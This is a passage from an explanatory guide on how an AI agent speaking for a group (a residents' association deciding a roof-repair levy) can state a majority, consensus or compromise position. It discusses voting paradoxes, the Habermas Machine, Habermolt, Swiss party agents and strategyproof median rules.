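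Premise-driven voting gives the group a coherent argument, but it can commit members to something none of them wants. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two of the three think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work and two think they could bear the cost. Each employee rejects one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. A premise-driven vote would still approve it, because each claim has majority support.

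Premise-driven voting also rewards dishonesty. If two of the households that think the lift is unnecessary falsely say they can't afford it, the majority on affordability disappears and the lift is rejected, which is what they wanted.

For most groups that will pay for a decision themselves, conclusion-driven voting is the better default. The agent can still pass on members' reasons. For example, it can report that six households oppose the lift, three because they don't need it and three because they can't afford it. The owner might then win over the households that can't afford it by paying part of the cost. Premise-driven voting suits bodies that must apply stated criteria, such as a committee that awards hardship grants and has to justify each decision.

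A group could instead accept an answer only when a large majority supports it. Under List and Pettit's result, the accepted answers to three linked questions are guaranteed not to contradict one another only if each answer needs support from more than two thirds of members. Six of nine is exactly two thirds, so the agent would have no position on need, cost or the lift itself.

The same difficulty can build up over months. List and Pettit describe a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. An agent that speaks for a group over time needs a record of the group's earlier positions and an instruction to ask members which position to revise when a new vote contradicts them.

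### Majorities of majorities

The opening example of three associations showed that a meeting of agents can approve something most members oppose. The opposing majority can be even larger when the groups are larger, for example if each of the three has nine members.

| Group | For | Against | Agent's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| C | 0 | 9 | No |
| Total | 10 | 17 | Yes, 2 to 1 |

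The proposal passes with the support of 10 of 27 people, or 37%. With 101 groups of 101 people, it could pass with about 25.5% support if bare majorities in 51 groups backed it.

Elections can go wrong in the same way. In *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002) call this the compound majority paradox, or referendum paradox, and note that it has occurred in the United States, the United Kingdom and France.

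Giving larger groups more votes doesn't help here, because all three groups are the same size. The problem is that an agent whose group splits 5 to 4 in favor reports only "yes". If the agents report their counts and the meeting adds them up, the proposal fails by 17 to 10. An agent can't force a meeting to count people instead of agents, but it can state its group's margin, which lets others notice the discrepancy.

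### How the order of discussion can change the result

Groups often settle questions one at a time, which gives influence to whoever sets the order. In the building with the leaking roof, suppose the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. If the first vote is between doing nothing and patching, doing nothing wins and then loses to replacing. If it is between patching and replacing, patching wins and then loses to doing nothing. If it is between replacing and doing nothing, replacing wins and then loses to patching. A chair who knows the members' preferences can therefore get any of the three results by holding that option back for the second vote.

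The chair has a similar opportunity with linked questions if earlier decisions bind later ones. If the households first vote on whether they need the lift and whether they can afford it, they have to install it. If they vote on the lift first, they reject it. They then agree that they need one, so to be consistent they have to conclude that they can't afford it, although six of the nine think they can.

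Botan, Rey and Terzopoulou (2022), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, studied what happens when some members are undecided. In their model, a group compares options two at a time, and anyone without an opinion on a pair adopts the majority's. Members also keep their own rankings consistent, so adopting the majority's view on one pair can determine their view on another. For example, a member might rank L above A and X above W but not have compared A with X. If the member follows the majority in ranking A above X, they must also rank L above W, even though the group hasn't discussed that pair.

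In the worst case, with five or more options, this process can turn an option that loses every pairwise contest into one that wins them all. The researchers simulated 20,000 random groups of 11 members with four options, and tried all 46,080 orders of discussion for each group. A chair could rarely make a chosen option win, but a well-meaning chair could often find an order that produced a Condorcet winner where there had been none.

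When the agent itself consults members in turn, its designer in effect chairs the discussion. The safest approach is to collect complete rankings before any discussion. If members can't rank everything, the agent can ask them to sort the options into tiers. Botan and colleagues prove that when everyone sorts the options this way, a Condorcet winner survives any order of discussion. An auditor can rerun the process in several orders and flag the result if it changes.

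### Why losers might accept the majority's view

Majority rule gives every household an equal vote, and it always produces a decision when nine households vote on two options. No household can block repairs that the other eight want. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin extend the argument for majority rule to more than two options. They list six conditions, including equal treatment of voters and options, a decisive result and no reward for voting dishonestly. Whenever any voting rule can meet all six, majority rule is the only one that does.

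On questions of fact, majorities also tend to be more accurate than individuals. If nine people each have a 60% chance of correctly judging whether the roof will survive the winter, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 73% of the time. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. The advantage disappears if a language model fills in everyone's answer from the same default stance, because nine copies of one guess are no more reliable than one.

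The main complaint about majority rule is that the same people may lose every time. If households' opinions were as random as coin flips, each household would win about 64% of two-option votes. But if the four households that want a high levy also vote together on the boiler, the garden and the lift, they could lose every vote by 5 to 4.

*Complexities of Majority Voting* offers a partial answer by noting that when a group decides several issues, there are usually many different majorities, so people who lose on one issue may win on another. This helps little in a building where votes always divide by income. The association can check for this by having the agent record how often each household loses.

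Losing also harms some members more than others. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that when stakes differ, total benefit is highest if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake. If each of the four high-levy households had twice as much at stake as each of the others, 60 euros would beat 20 by 8 to 5. Stakes are hard to measure, though, because every household has a reason to exaggerate its own.

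Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision that went against them. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used a randomised experiment with 181 online workers in the United States to test how to increase it. Participants voted on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of 30 dollars an hour. The researchers then showed each participant a simulated decision that went against them.

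Some participants first explored a display of where others stood on each proposal, which included recordings of people with low, medium and high support describing their experiences. Among people who had not taken an AI interview, the display raised understanding of how the decision came about by 0.77 standard deviations and trust in it by 0.71, both large effects. The effect on willingness to comply was smaller and less certain (0.34, p = 0.06).

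Some participants had also taken a 45-minute voice interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. They felt more heard (0.51), but the interview had little effect on most other measures. For them, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that interviewees may have felt more invested and taken the loss harder. If a group's agent interviews its members, they may therefore be harder to reconcile to a loss than people who only vote.

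The participants had no agent speaking for them and nothing at stake in the result, so the findings carry over to group representatives only by analogy. More worryingly, the researchers had selected the profiles in the display so that average support matched the decision they had already chosen, and people trusted the decision more after seeing this skewed picture. An association should therefore show members the real distribution of views, and it shouldn't treat their trust as proof that the agent counted correctly.

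### Sample wording for a majority mandate

A mandate for the levy could read:

> You speak for the nine households on the attached list. Use only the preferences they confirmed on 3 March. State the levy that a majority prefers to every other levy, which is 20 euros a month. Whenever you state it, give the margin against the alternative under discussion. Against 60 euros, it is five households to four. Do not call this position unanimous, a consensus or a compromise, and do not say that most households want to pay exactly 20 euros. If a decision depends on several linked questions, report the households' vote on the decision itself before answering the others. If they have not voted on it, say so. If the meeting decides by counting agents, ask it to record how many households are on each side. If someone proposes an option that the households have not considered, say that you have no position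 on it and ask them. If a vote is tied, report the tie. This mandate ends on 30 June.

The mandate requires the margin against a particular alternative because the median's margin depends on what it is compared with. Twenty euros beats 60 by 5 to 4, but it beats 100 by 5 to 2 if the two households that want 60 have no preference between 20 and 100, which are equally far from 60. An agent that could choose the comparison could make the position look much more popular than it is. If the association also wants to record the four households' reasons, it can attach a minority statement.

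## Instructing the agent to state a consensus

To look for a consensus on the levy, the agent compares the ranges that the nine households would accept. No amount falls within all nine, because the two households that would rather pay nothing would accept at most 15 euros, and the household that wants to pay 100 would accept no less than 30.

### Four meanings of consensus

An association that asks its agent for "the consensus view" could mean at least four things.

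The strictest is unanimity, where every member accepts the position. Unanimity gives each household a veto, and for the levy it is impossible.

A looser version requires acceptance by a fixed share of members. The agent counts how many ranges contain each levy:

| Levy (euros a month) | Households that would accept it |
|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 5 |
| Above 15 but below 20 | 3 |
| 20 or more but below 25 | 5 |
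| 25 | 6 |
| Above 25 but below 30 | 4 |
| 30 to 40 | 5 |
| Above 40, up to 80 | 4 |
| Above 80 | 2 or fewer |

25 euros is the only amount that all six households would accept. Two of them would accept nothing higher, and another would accept nothing lower.

In some groups, the agent circulates a proposal and treats it as the group's position unless somebody objects by a deadline. This form of consensus asks the least of members and is the easiest to abuse. If the agent proposed 25 euros in August, while the three households that reject that amount were on holiday, it could truthfully report that nobody had objected. The deliberation website Habermolt takes a milder approach to absent members. When someone adds a statement, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent returns to it, which Low and colleagues call "lazy consensus". An agent that relies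 on silence should at least report how many members replied.

Finally, members may agree on reasons without agreeing on a conclusion. All nine households could believe that the roof is failing, that delay will raise the bill and that the levy shouldn't force anyone to move out, and still want levies ranging from 0 to 100 euros. (The Deliberative Reason Index, which researchers use to study deliberation, compares agreement on reasons with agreement on conclusions.) The agent can usefully tell the owner about these shared reasons, as long as it doesn't call them a consensus on the levy.

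### Choosing the share and protecting minorities

If five acceptances are enough for a consensus, the agent could state a levy of 0, 20 or 40 euros, but if seven are needed, it has no consensus to state. The association should therefore fix the required share of acceptances before it sees anyone's range.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) studied rules that decide which options a group consents to. Members rate the options and mark the ones they find acceptable. The rule returns every option that passes, which could be all of them or none. The researchers prove that the only rules that meet four conditions are those that pass an option when at least a fixed share of members accept it. The conditions are that the rule evaluates each option separately, treats members alike, treats options alike if every member rates them the same, and never drops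 an option because one more member accepts it.

These properties are attractive for a residents' association, because any household can check the count and nobody can defeat the 25-euro levy by adding another proposal to the list. But a count of acceptances doesn't show whether the objectors to an option are a few scattered households or a bloc that ranks it last. For example, five households would accept a levy of zero, but the other four consider it the worst available outcome.

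To protect such a bloc, Dong and colleagues adapt an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, who proposed that a coalition's power to block options should match its size. A coalition S, drawn from n members, blocks an option c if everyone in S finds c unacceptable and

μ(B) > 1 − |S|/n

B is the set of options that everyone in S prefers to c, and μ(B) is B's share of all options. Suppose levies from 0 to 80 euros are under discussion. The four high-levy households all reject zero and prefer every other levy to it, so μ(B) is 100%. They need only 56% (1 − 4/9) to block an option, so they block zero. The five low-levy households all reject 60 euros and prefer anything lower, which is 75% of the range. They need only 44%, so they block 60. Checking every levy this way leaves those from 20 to 40 euros, and the requirement of six acceptances then selects 25.

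Moulin showed that blocking power in proportion to size is the most a rule can give every coalition without sometimes leaving the group with no option. But the method depends on the list of options. If the list ran to 200 euros, the levies up to 80 would be only 40% of it, and the four households might no longer be able to block zero. Someone could weaken them by adding levies nobody wants to the list.

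### When no consensus exists

If the mandate requires seven acceptances, the agent should say that the households have no consensus. It can add that 25 euros comes closest, with six acceptances, and that two households find it too high and one too low. It shouldn't call six acceptances "broad agreement".

The group still needs a fallback in case the consensus rule produces no answer. Any fallback rewards the members who prefer it, because they can bring it about by refusing everything else. Suppose the mandate requires six acceptances and each household prefers levies nearer its own figure. Exactly six households accept 25 euros, so it fails if one of those households refuses.

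| Fallback | Households that prefer it to 25 euros | How many of them could defeat 25 euros by withdrawing their acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| No levy | 4 | 2 |
| The majority view, 20 euros | 5 | 3 |
| The owner's proposal, say 60 euros | 4 | 3 |

If the fallback is no levy, the two households that want to pay 10 euros have a reason to claim that 25 is too much. If the fallback is the owner's 60 euros, the households that want to pay 60 or 70 have a reason to claim that 25 is too little. An agent that believes these answers will report that there is no consensus even though there is one.

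A group could choose a fallback that nobody likes, such as leaving the decision to the city. This removes most of the reward for refusing, but it puts more pressure on members whom a bad outcome would hurt most. Collecting the ranges before anyone knows the fallback also helps, though members may guess it. Requiring unanimity and otherwise changing nothing is the worst choice for a building with a leaking roof, because either of the households that want no levy could keep it at zero indefinitely.

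### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Many consensus positions are texts, like those the Habermas Machine drafts. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it from two language models and tested it on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works as follows:

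1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?"
2. A model with 70 billion parameters drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats this to get several finalists. Participants rank the finalists themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
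5. Participants privately criticise the winning statement.
6. The system drafts new statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and selects among them in the same way. Participants then say whether they prefer the first or the revised winner.

A round takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to one another.

In the main trial, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for each statement that their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for the statements' greater length (126 words on average, against 105). The human mediators were amateurs, so the trial doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

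Between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the statement revised using the critiques to the first one. This might have been because people like a text more after working on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements came from a system that hadn't seen the critiques. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

Group members' views also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the proportion whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions, with no mediator, showed no such change. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to reflect the British population, produced similar results.

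Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because they think it came from a fair process, even if they don't fully share its position. This is a problem for using such statements as a mandate, because a group's representative needs to know whether members accept the commitment in the text, and an endorsement rating doesn't show that. For example, a tenant could endorse a text that says "residents hold a range of views on the levy, and most want the roof repaired soon" while refusing to pay more than 15 euros.

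Some critics object to aiming for consensus at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because he never held that discussion should be organised to end in consensus. The objection is stronger when members haven't yet worked out what they think than when the group has to send somebody a single position by Friday, as the nine households do.

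### What happened to minority views

To estimate how much weight the minority's opinions had in each group statement, the researchers turned each text into a list of numbers and measured where it fell on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques.

The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to criticise it, and the revision then moves towards the minority's view. If so, the minority's extra weight depends on its members writing critiques. They would lose that weight if the agent skipped this step to save time, or if they didn't reply.

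A minority could influence the text and still lose supporters. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Outside raters found no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether a statement included the minority view.

Ordinary language models may do worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test in which models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two topics, tariffs and how AI is changing people's lives. Every model was worse at representing people who thought they held a minority view than at representing everyone else. An association that asks a chatbot to summarise its members' emails would probably get the same bias.

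*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later paper by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), describes how the machine could be unfair. The model that predicts rankings may be more accurate for some people, such as those who write in standard English, than for others. The drafts may leave out a viewpoint, since the only check on their variety was that no two were identical. The rule that combines the rankings could also give minorities more or less weight. An earlier version of the machine was tested with several such rules, including one based only on the most dissatisfied participant.

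Generating more candidate statements doesn't reliably help the people the final statement serves worst. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested the Habermas method with 1 to 50 candidates, using a fairly small model and groups of fewer than five people. On an egalitarian measure where lower is better, the average score was 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with 50.

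### A majority can choose a "consensus" text

Since the Schulze method always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, it is a majority rule even when the drafts are attempts at common ground. Suppose the nine households rank two drafts, one proposing 20 euros and the other 25. Five households prefer 20, so that draft wins, although only five would accept it and six would accept 25. This can happen because the method uses only rankings, which don't show what members would accept.

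Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the Habermas Machine in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. They call the Schulze method "inherently majoritarian" and point out that the minority's weight in the 2024 trial is an average over many groups, so it doesn't guarantee the minority any weight in a particular group.

They also see a danger in the method's resistance to clones. For example, a model might write 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If members see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, the insulting one wins, because the method in effect treats the other 99 as a single option.

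The researchers would use Moulin's blocking rule instead. If 30% of a group agree that 70% of the possible statements are better than a particular draft, that draft is rejected. In the example, even a small minority could block the insult, because its members rank 99% of the statements above the insult.

A group can choose its statement by a procedure called vote by veto. With nine households and ten drafts, the households take turns in a random order, and each strikes out the remaining draft it likes least. The last draft becomes the group's statement. An association could do this on paper in a few minutes, and unlike the Schulze method, it guarantees that every household, however outnumbered, can rule out one draft.

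In tests on simulated preferences, Chooi and colleagues found that the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a sizeable coalition could block. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly did well, but much less so when they hadn't been adapted to the population. ChatGPT generated both the statements and the preferences, so it is hard to say how the results would carry over to real tenants.

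### Habermolt's comparison of ten methods

Even a fair selection rule can produce a text too vague to use. All nine households might accept "residents should contribute fairly to repairs", but the owner can't bill them on that basis.

Low and colleagues measured this problem on Habermolt, where agents propose consensus statements and rank one another's, and the Schulze method determines the winner. They compared the winners from ten deliberations with statements from nine other methods. The simplest prompted a language model once to read all the opinions and write one statement. Others had a model write 15 candidates for the agents to rank, or had each agent write a statement close to its own user's opinion.

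Two AI judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every statement on two measures. For representativeness, the judge read an agent's profile and opinion and decided whether the statement represented that agent better than one of the single-request statements, which served as a baseline. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted only the verdicts that stayed the same. For actionability, the judge scored the statement from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (close to finished legislation).

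| Method | Win rate against the baseline (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Single request, baseline | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Single request, "be specific" | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Single request, "strongest position" | 0.42 / 0.71 | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| Habermolt's own method | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Habermolt's rankings, counted differently | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |

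Habermolt's own method was the most representative under both judges, but its statements were vague. A score of 2 means a statement gives a general direction without specifying who should do what. The platform had told its agents to rank vague statements low. Asking a model to be specific produced the most actionable statements, but they represented fewer agents than Habermolt's did.

How many fewer is unclear. The specific statements beat the baseline for only 26% of agents according to the GPT judge, but for 87% according to the Claude judge, close to Habermolt's 93%. If the Claude judge's figure is right, a group loses very little by being specific. Ten deliberations are too few to settle this, and no human participant rated any of the statements.

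The baseline is also an odd standard for consensus, because its prompt calls for the position that the majority would actively endorse. A statement that beats it represents more agents than a statement of the majority view does. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that everyone, or any fixed share, would accept the text. Opinions that Habermolt's agents write from memory also tend to be alike, so a generic statement could match them well without representing the people behind them.

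Counting the same rankings by another method hardly changed the results, so the Schulze method doesn't explain them. Letting agents write the candidate statements may have helped, but those statements also built up over weeks, while the competing methods worked in a single pass.

Low and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants both qualities could have a model rewrite the winning statement to be more specific. This is risky for a group representative. If the model changed "contribute fairly" to "pay 40 euros a month", four of the nine households would reject the result. The agent would have to take the rewritten text back to its members and count acceptances again.

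### The Swiss party agents

Gudiño-Rosero, Yang and Helbing built digital twins of Swiss parties, which are the closest test so far of an AI agent that states a group's position. Habermolt's agents each represent one person, and the Habermas Machine represents nobody.

The researchers had a language model turn each lawmaker's record into knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. Each graph covers one policy area, such as tax or immigration, and connects documents, policies, votes and the people a policy affects, such as part-time workers. When a new bill comes up, the lawmaker agent searches the relevant graph and writes a position with its reasons and evidence. An auditor can trace a claim in that position to a particular speech or vote, which would be much harder with a model that had only been trained on the record.

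In each of the five rounds, the party twin acts as mediator and circulates four drafts. Each lawmaker agent lists what a draft gets right about its position, what it omits and what it distorts, and ends with a one-sentence verdict. The lawmaker agents never see one another's positions.

Only the verdict counts towards the rating. Language models tend to choose the middle of a scale when someone asks them for a number, so the researchers compared each verdict with five reference sentences that run from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Software turned the similarities into probabilities p₁ to p₅, and the rating is their weighted average:

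r = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

To find out how much of a party a statement represents, the researchers sorted its lawmakers into factions by how they had voted in parliament. A faction counts as covered if its members' average rating of the statement is at least 3.75. Coverage is the share of factions that meet this bar:

C(S) = (1/K) × (number of factions with an average rating of at least 3.75)

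where S is the statement and K the number of factions. In the thesis's illustration, a party has four factions with 5, 4, 2 and 2 lawmakers, and their average ratings of a statement are 4.31, 3.96, 3.12 and 2.58. The first two factions are covered, so coverage is 2/4, or 0.5. Those two factions contain nine of the 13 lawmakers, but each faction counts equally, so ignoring a faction of two costs as much as ignoring a faction of five.

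However, the system chooses drafts by their average rating across all lawmakers, not by coverage. The statement in the illustration averages 3.75. Suppose a second draft gets 3.70 from the largest faction and 3.75 from each of the others. It covers three of the four factions, but its average is 3.73, so the system would reject it. A designer who cares about factions should use coverage to choose the statement as well as to evaluate it.

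#### Comparison with press releases

The researchers tested the system on 12 Swiss bills and initiatives that went to a popular vote between January 2024 and February 2026. For each one they compared the coverage of the drafts with the coverage of the party's official press release:

coverage gap = average coverage of the round's four drafts − coverage of the press release

A positive gap means that the drafts covered more of the party's factions. The table shows how often the gap was clearly positive after five rounds, meaning that the whole 95% confidence interval was above zero. Some parties have fewer than 12 cases because the researchers couldn't find a press release for every vote. The second column of results uses ratings based on the lawmakers' own speeches about the bill instead of ratings by lawmaker agents. The last column gives the correlation between these two kinds of rating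 for the party's press releases.

| Party | Drafts clearly better, rated by lawmaker agents | Drafts clearly better, rated from speeches | Correlation between the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Die Mitte (The Centre) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
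| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | Not reported |

Across all parties, the drafts were clearly better in 47 of 62 cases, even though the mediator had to stay within 200 tokens and the press releases could be any length. The advantage was greatest for left-wing and centrist parties.

The comparison favours the drafts because the mediator revised them in response to the lawmaker agents' complaints, and the same agents then rated them. Nobody wrote the press releases for these raters. Press officers also want to persuade voters and make the party look united, so the party may want a release that leaves out internal doubts. Gudiño-Rosero therefore says that a higher score doesn't make the generated statement a more authentic party position.

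Ratings based on speeches provide a partial check, because they don't come from the agents that guided the revisions. With these ratings, most of the advantage remains for the Social Democrats, the Greens and Die Mitte. For FDP.The Liberals, it falls from nine cases in ten to three in seven.

The correlation between the agents' judgments of press releases and those the lawmakers' own speeches would suggest is 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. A high coverage score for the Swiss People's Party is therefore weak evidence about its real lawmakers. Die Mitte has one of the best coverage results, but its correlation is only 0.25, so that result should be less convincing than it looks.

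Gudiño-Rosero offers two possible explanations for the weaker match on the right. Conservative politicians may hold more varied views, or they may spend more of their speeches describing how things are and less saying what they want done, which makes their positions harder for a model to extract. The model's training data could also be responsible. Whatever the cause, if several parties used such agents, some would be represented less accurately than others.

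Removing the mediator didn't help. When each lawmaker agent wrote its own draft and the highest-rated draft won, the coverage gap was lower for all three parties tested.

#### How a bridging text can hide disagreement

The statement generated for Die Mitte on the Climate Fund Initiative illustrates the style of these texts. The initiative would have put 0.5% to 1% of GDP a year into a climate fund. The party rejected it in a press release, citing its cost, possible new taxes and the billions of francs the government already spends. The generated statement also rejected it, but began by calling climate protection and social justice important goals. It added worries about cantons, households, duplicated programmes and centralisation, and ended with "we cannot support it".

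A lawmaker who cares about any of these points can find a phrase to approve of, but a voter can't tell which concerns the whole party shares, which belong to a small faction, or whether the lawmakers disagree at all. Coverage measures whether factions recognise their views in a statement, and Gudiño-Rosero warns that blending minority concerns into one voice can raise it while hiding controversies that voters need to know about. The thesis recommends that future versions state the party's recommendation explicitly and list the points its representatives disagree on. Nobody has tested whether coverage would stay as high in that format.

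A sentence from the tenants' agent such as "we support the repairs, provided that the levy stays affordable" has the same defect. Each household could read its own limit into "affordable", and they would discover their disagreement when the first bill arrived.

### Sample wording for a consensus mandate

The Habermas Machine, Habermolt and the Swiss party agents all choose the best of the drafts they have, so they produce a winning statement even if most members would reject every draft. A consensus mandate therefore needs an acceptance test after the text has been chosen. For the levy, it could read:

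> You speak for the nine households on the attached list. State a position as their consensus only if at least six of them have confirmed that they would accept that exact position. Silence does not count as acceptance. The only levy that meets this condition, based on the ranges they confirmed on 3 March, is 25 euros a month. Whenever you state it, say that six of the nine households accept it, two find it too high and one finds it too low. Do not describe it as unanimous or as what most households would prefer. You may say that all nine agree on a reason or a goal if each has confirmed it, but do not present this as agreement on the levy. If someone proposes different wording or a different amount, check it against the confirmed ranges. If the ranges do not show whether six households would accept it, ask the households. If no position has six acceptances, say that the households have no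 consensus and that the association will vote on the levy at its next meeting. This mandate ends on 30 June.

The fallback in this version is a majority vote, which would probably produce 20 euros. The two households that want to pay 10 euros and the one that wants to pay 20 would all gain if the consensus failed, so the association should be suspicious if any of them starts calling 25 euros unacceptable after reading the mandate.

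## Instructing the agent to state a compromise

The quickest way to find a compromise on the levy is to average the nine preferred amounts, which gives 330 / 9 = 36.67 euros a month. No household proposed that figure. Five households would accept it, but it is too high for the four that want to pay 0 or 10 euros, and more than twice what the two that want to pay 0 would tolerate.

### The mean and the median

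The median and the mean both put the agent's position close to what the members prefer, but by different measures. Let vᵢ be the levy that household i prefers and p the agent's position. The median minimizes the sum of the distances, Σ|vᵢ − p|, and the mean minimizes the sum of the squared distances, Σ(vᵢ − p)².

Raising p by one euro brings it closer to every household above it and takes it further from every household below it, so the sum of plain distances is smallest at the middle household's amount. Squaring the distances gives more weight to households far from p, so one that is 80 euros away counts as much as 16 that are 20 euros away. Without the household that wants to pay 100 euros, the mean would be only 28.75 euros.

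The agent could also choose the midpoint between the lowest and highest figures, which is 50 euros. This makes the largest distance between the compromise and any member's figure as small as possible.

| Position (euros) | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances | Largest distance | Households that would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (median) | **270** | 13,100 | 80 | 5 |
| 36.67 (mean) | 286.67 | **10,600** | 63.33 | 5 |
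| 50 (halfway between the extremes) | 300 | 12,200 | **50** | 4 |

Squaring the distances is reasonable if a levy that is 40 euros off hurts a household more than twice as much as one that is 20 euros off. But it treats paying 40 euros too much as no worse than paying 40 euros too little, which is hard to defend if some households are short of money.

### Exaggerated claims

Suppose the household that wants to pay 100 euros claims to want 190. The mean rises from 36.67 to 46.67 euros, which is closer to what the household really wants, while the median stays at 20. A claim of 670 euros would bring the mean to exactly 100. The households that want no levy can't pull the mean back down, because they can't claim less than zero.

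A cap on claims limits exaggeration, but if everyone exaggerates as far as they can, the levy depends on the cap. With a cap of 120 euros, five households would claim 0 and four would claim 120, so the levy, which is the mean claim, would be 53.33 euros.

The median removes the incentive to exaggerate, provided that each household likes levies less the further they are from its favourite. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains why. A household that wants 60 euros would like the median to be higher than 20, but its claim is already above the median, so claiming more changes nothing. It can move the median only by claiming less than 20, which would lower the median.

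In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules have this property. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) gives a compact version of the theorem. Suppose a rule treats all members alike, never rewards misreporting, and never picks a position when another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. It must then have the form

p = median(v₁, …, vₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

where a₁ to aₙ₋₁ are fixed amounts that don't depend on what members report. The ordinary median is the version with half the fixed amounts at each end of the scale. Averaging doesn't fit the formula, so it must sometimes reward a lie. Rules that do fit it also resist coordinated lies, since no group of members can misreport together in a way that benefits all of them.

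The fixed amounts let an association reach a compromise in which no household can gain by misstating its preference. Suppose it chooses 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 euros before anyone states a preference. The agent combines these with the nine households' figures and takes the median of the 17, which is 40 euros. If the household that wants 20 euros wanted 60 instead, the result would rise from 40 to 50, whereas the ordinary median would jump from 20 to 60. The weakness is that whoever picks the fixed amounts has a lot of influence. If all eight were 60 euros, the levy would be 60.

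Members may still not believe that honesty is safe. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) applies a stricter test, under which the worst result of an honest answer must be at least as good as the best result of a lie. The median fails this test when there are three or more voters. A household that wants a levy of 60 euros might say so and end up with no levy because everyone else wants none, or it might lie and still get 60 because everyone else asks for 60. The agent can help by showing each household, after the count, that no other claim would have brought the result closer to its preference.

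### Reaching the average through discussion

People can also arrive at an average by talking. The standard description of this process is a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974 as a way for experts to pool their probability estimates. The psychologist John French had proposed a simpler version in 1956. In each round, every member replaces their opinion with an average of the opinions they hear:

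xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is member i's opinion in round t and wᵢⱼ is the weight member i gives to member j. No weight is negative, and each member's weights, including the weight they give themselves, add up to 1.

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) explains that a group always reaches agreement if everyone gives their own opinion some weight and at least one member's opinion can reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. If members ignore their own opinions, the group may never agree. For example, two people with different views who each keep adopting the other's will swap views forever.

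The final opinion is a weighted average of the starting ones, in which members count for more if others give them more weight. Dhayalkar notes in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) that it is the plain mean if the weights each member *receives* also add up to 1. Suppose that in every round each of the nine households moves halfway towards the group's current average. The household that wants to pay nothing goes to 18.33 euros, then 27.50, then 32.08. The household that wants 100 goes to 68.33, then 52.50, then 44.58. They all approach the starting average of 36.67, which the agent could have calculated before the discussion.

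### Stubborn members and separate camps

Real discussions often end without agreement. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen explained this by letting members stay attached to their starting opinions:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0)

A member with λᵢ = 1 averages opinions as in DeGroot's model, and a member with λᵢ = 0 never changes opinion. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, experiments with small and medium-sized groups have supported this model, while many rival models lack such support.

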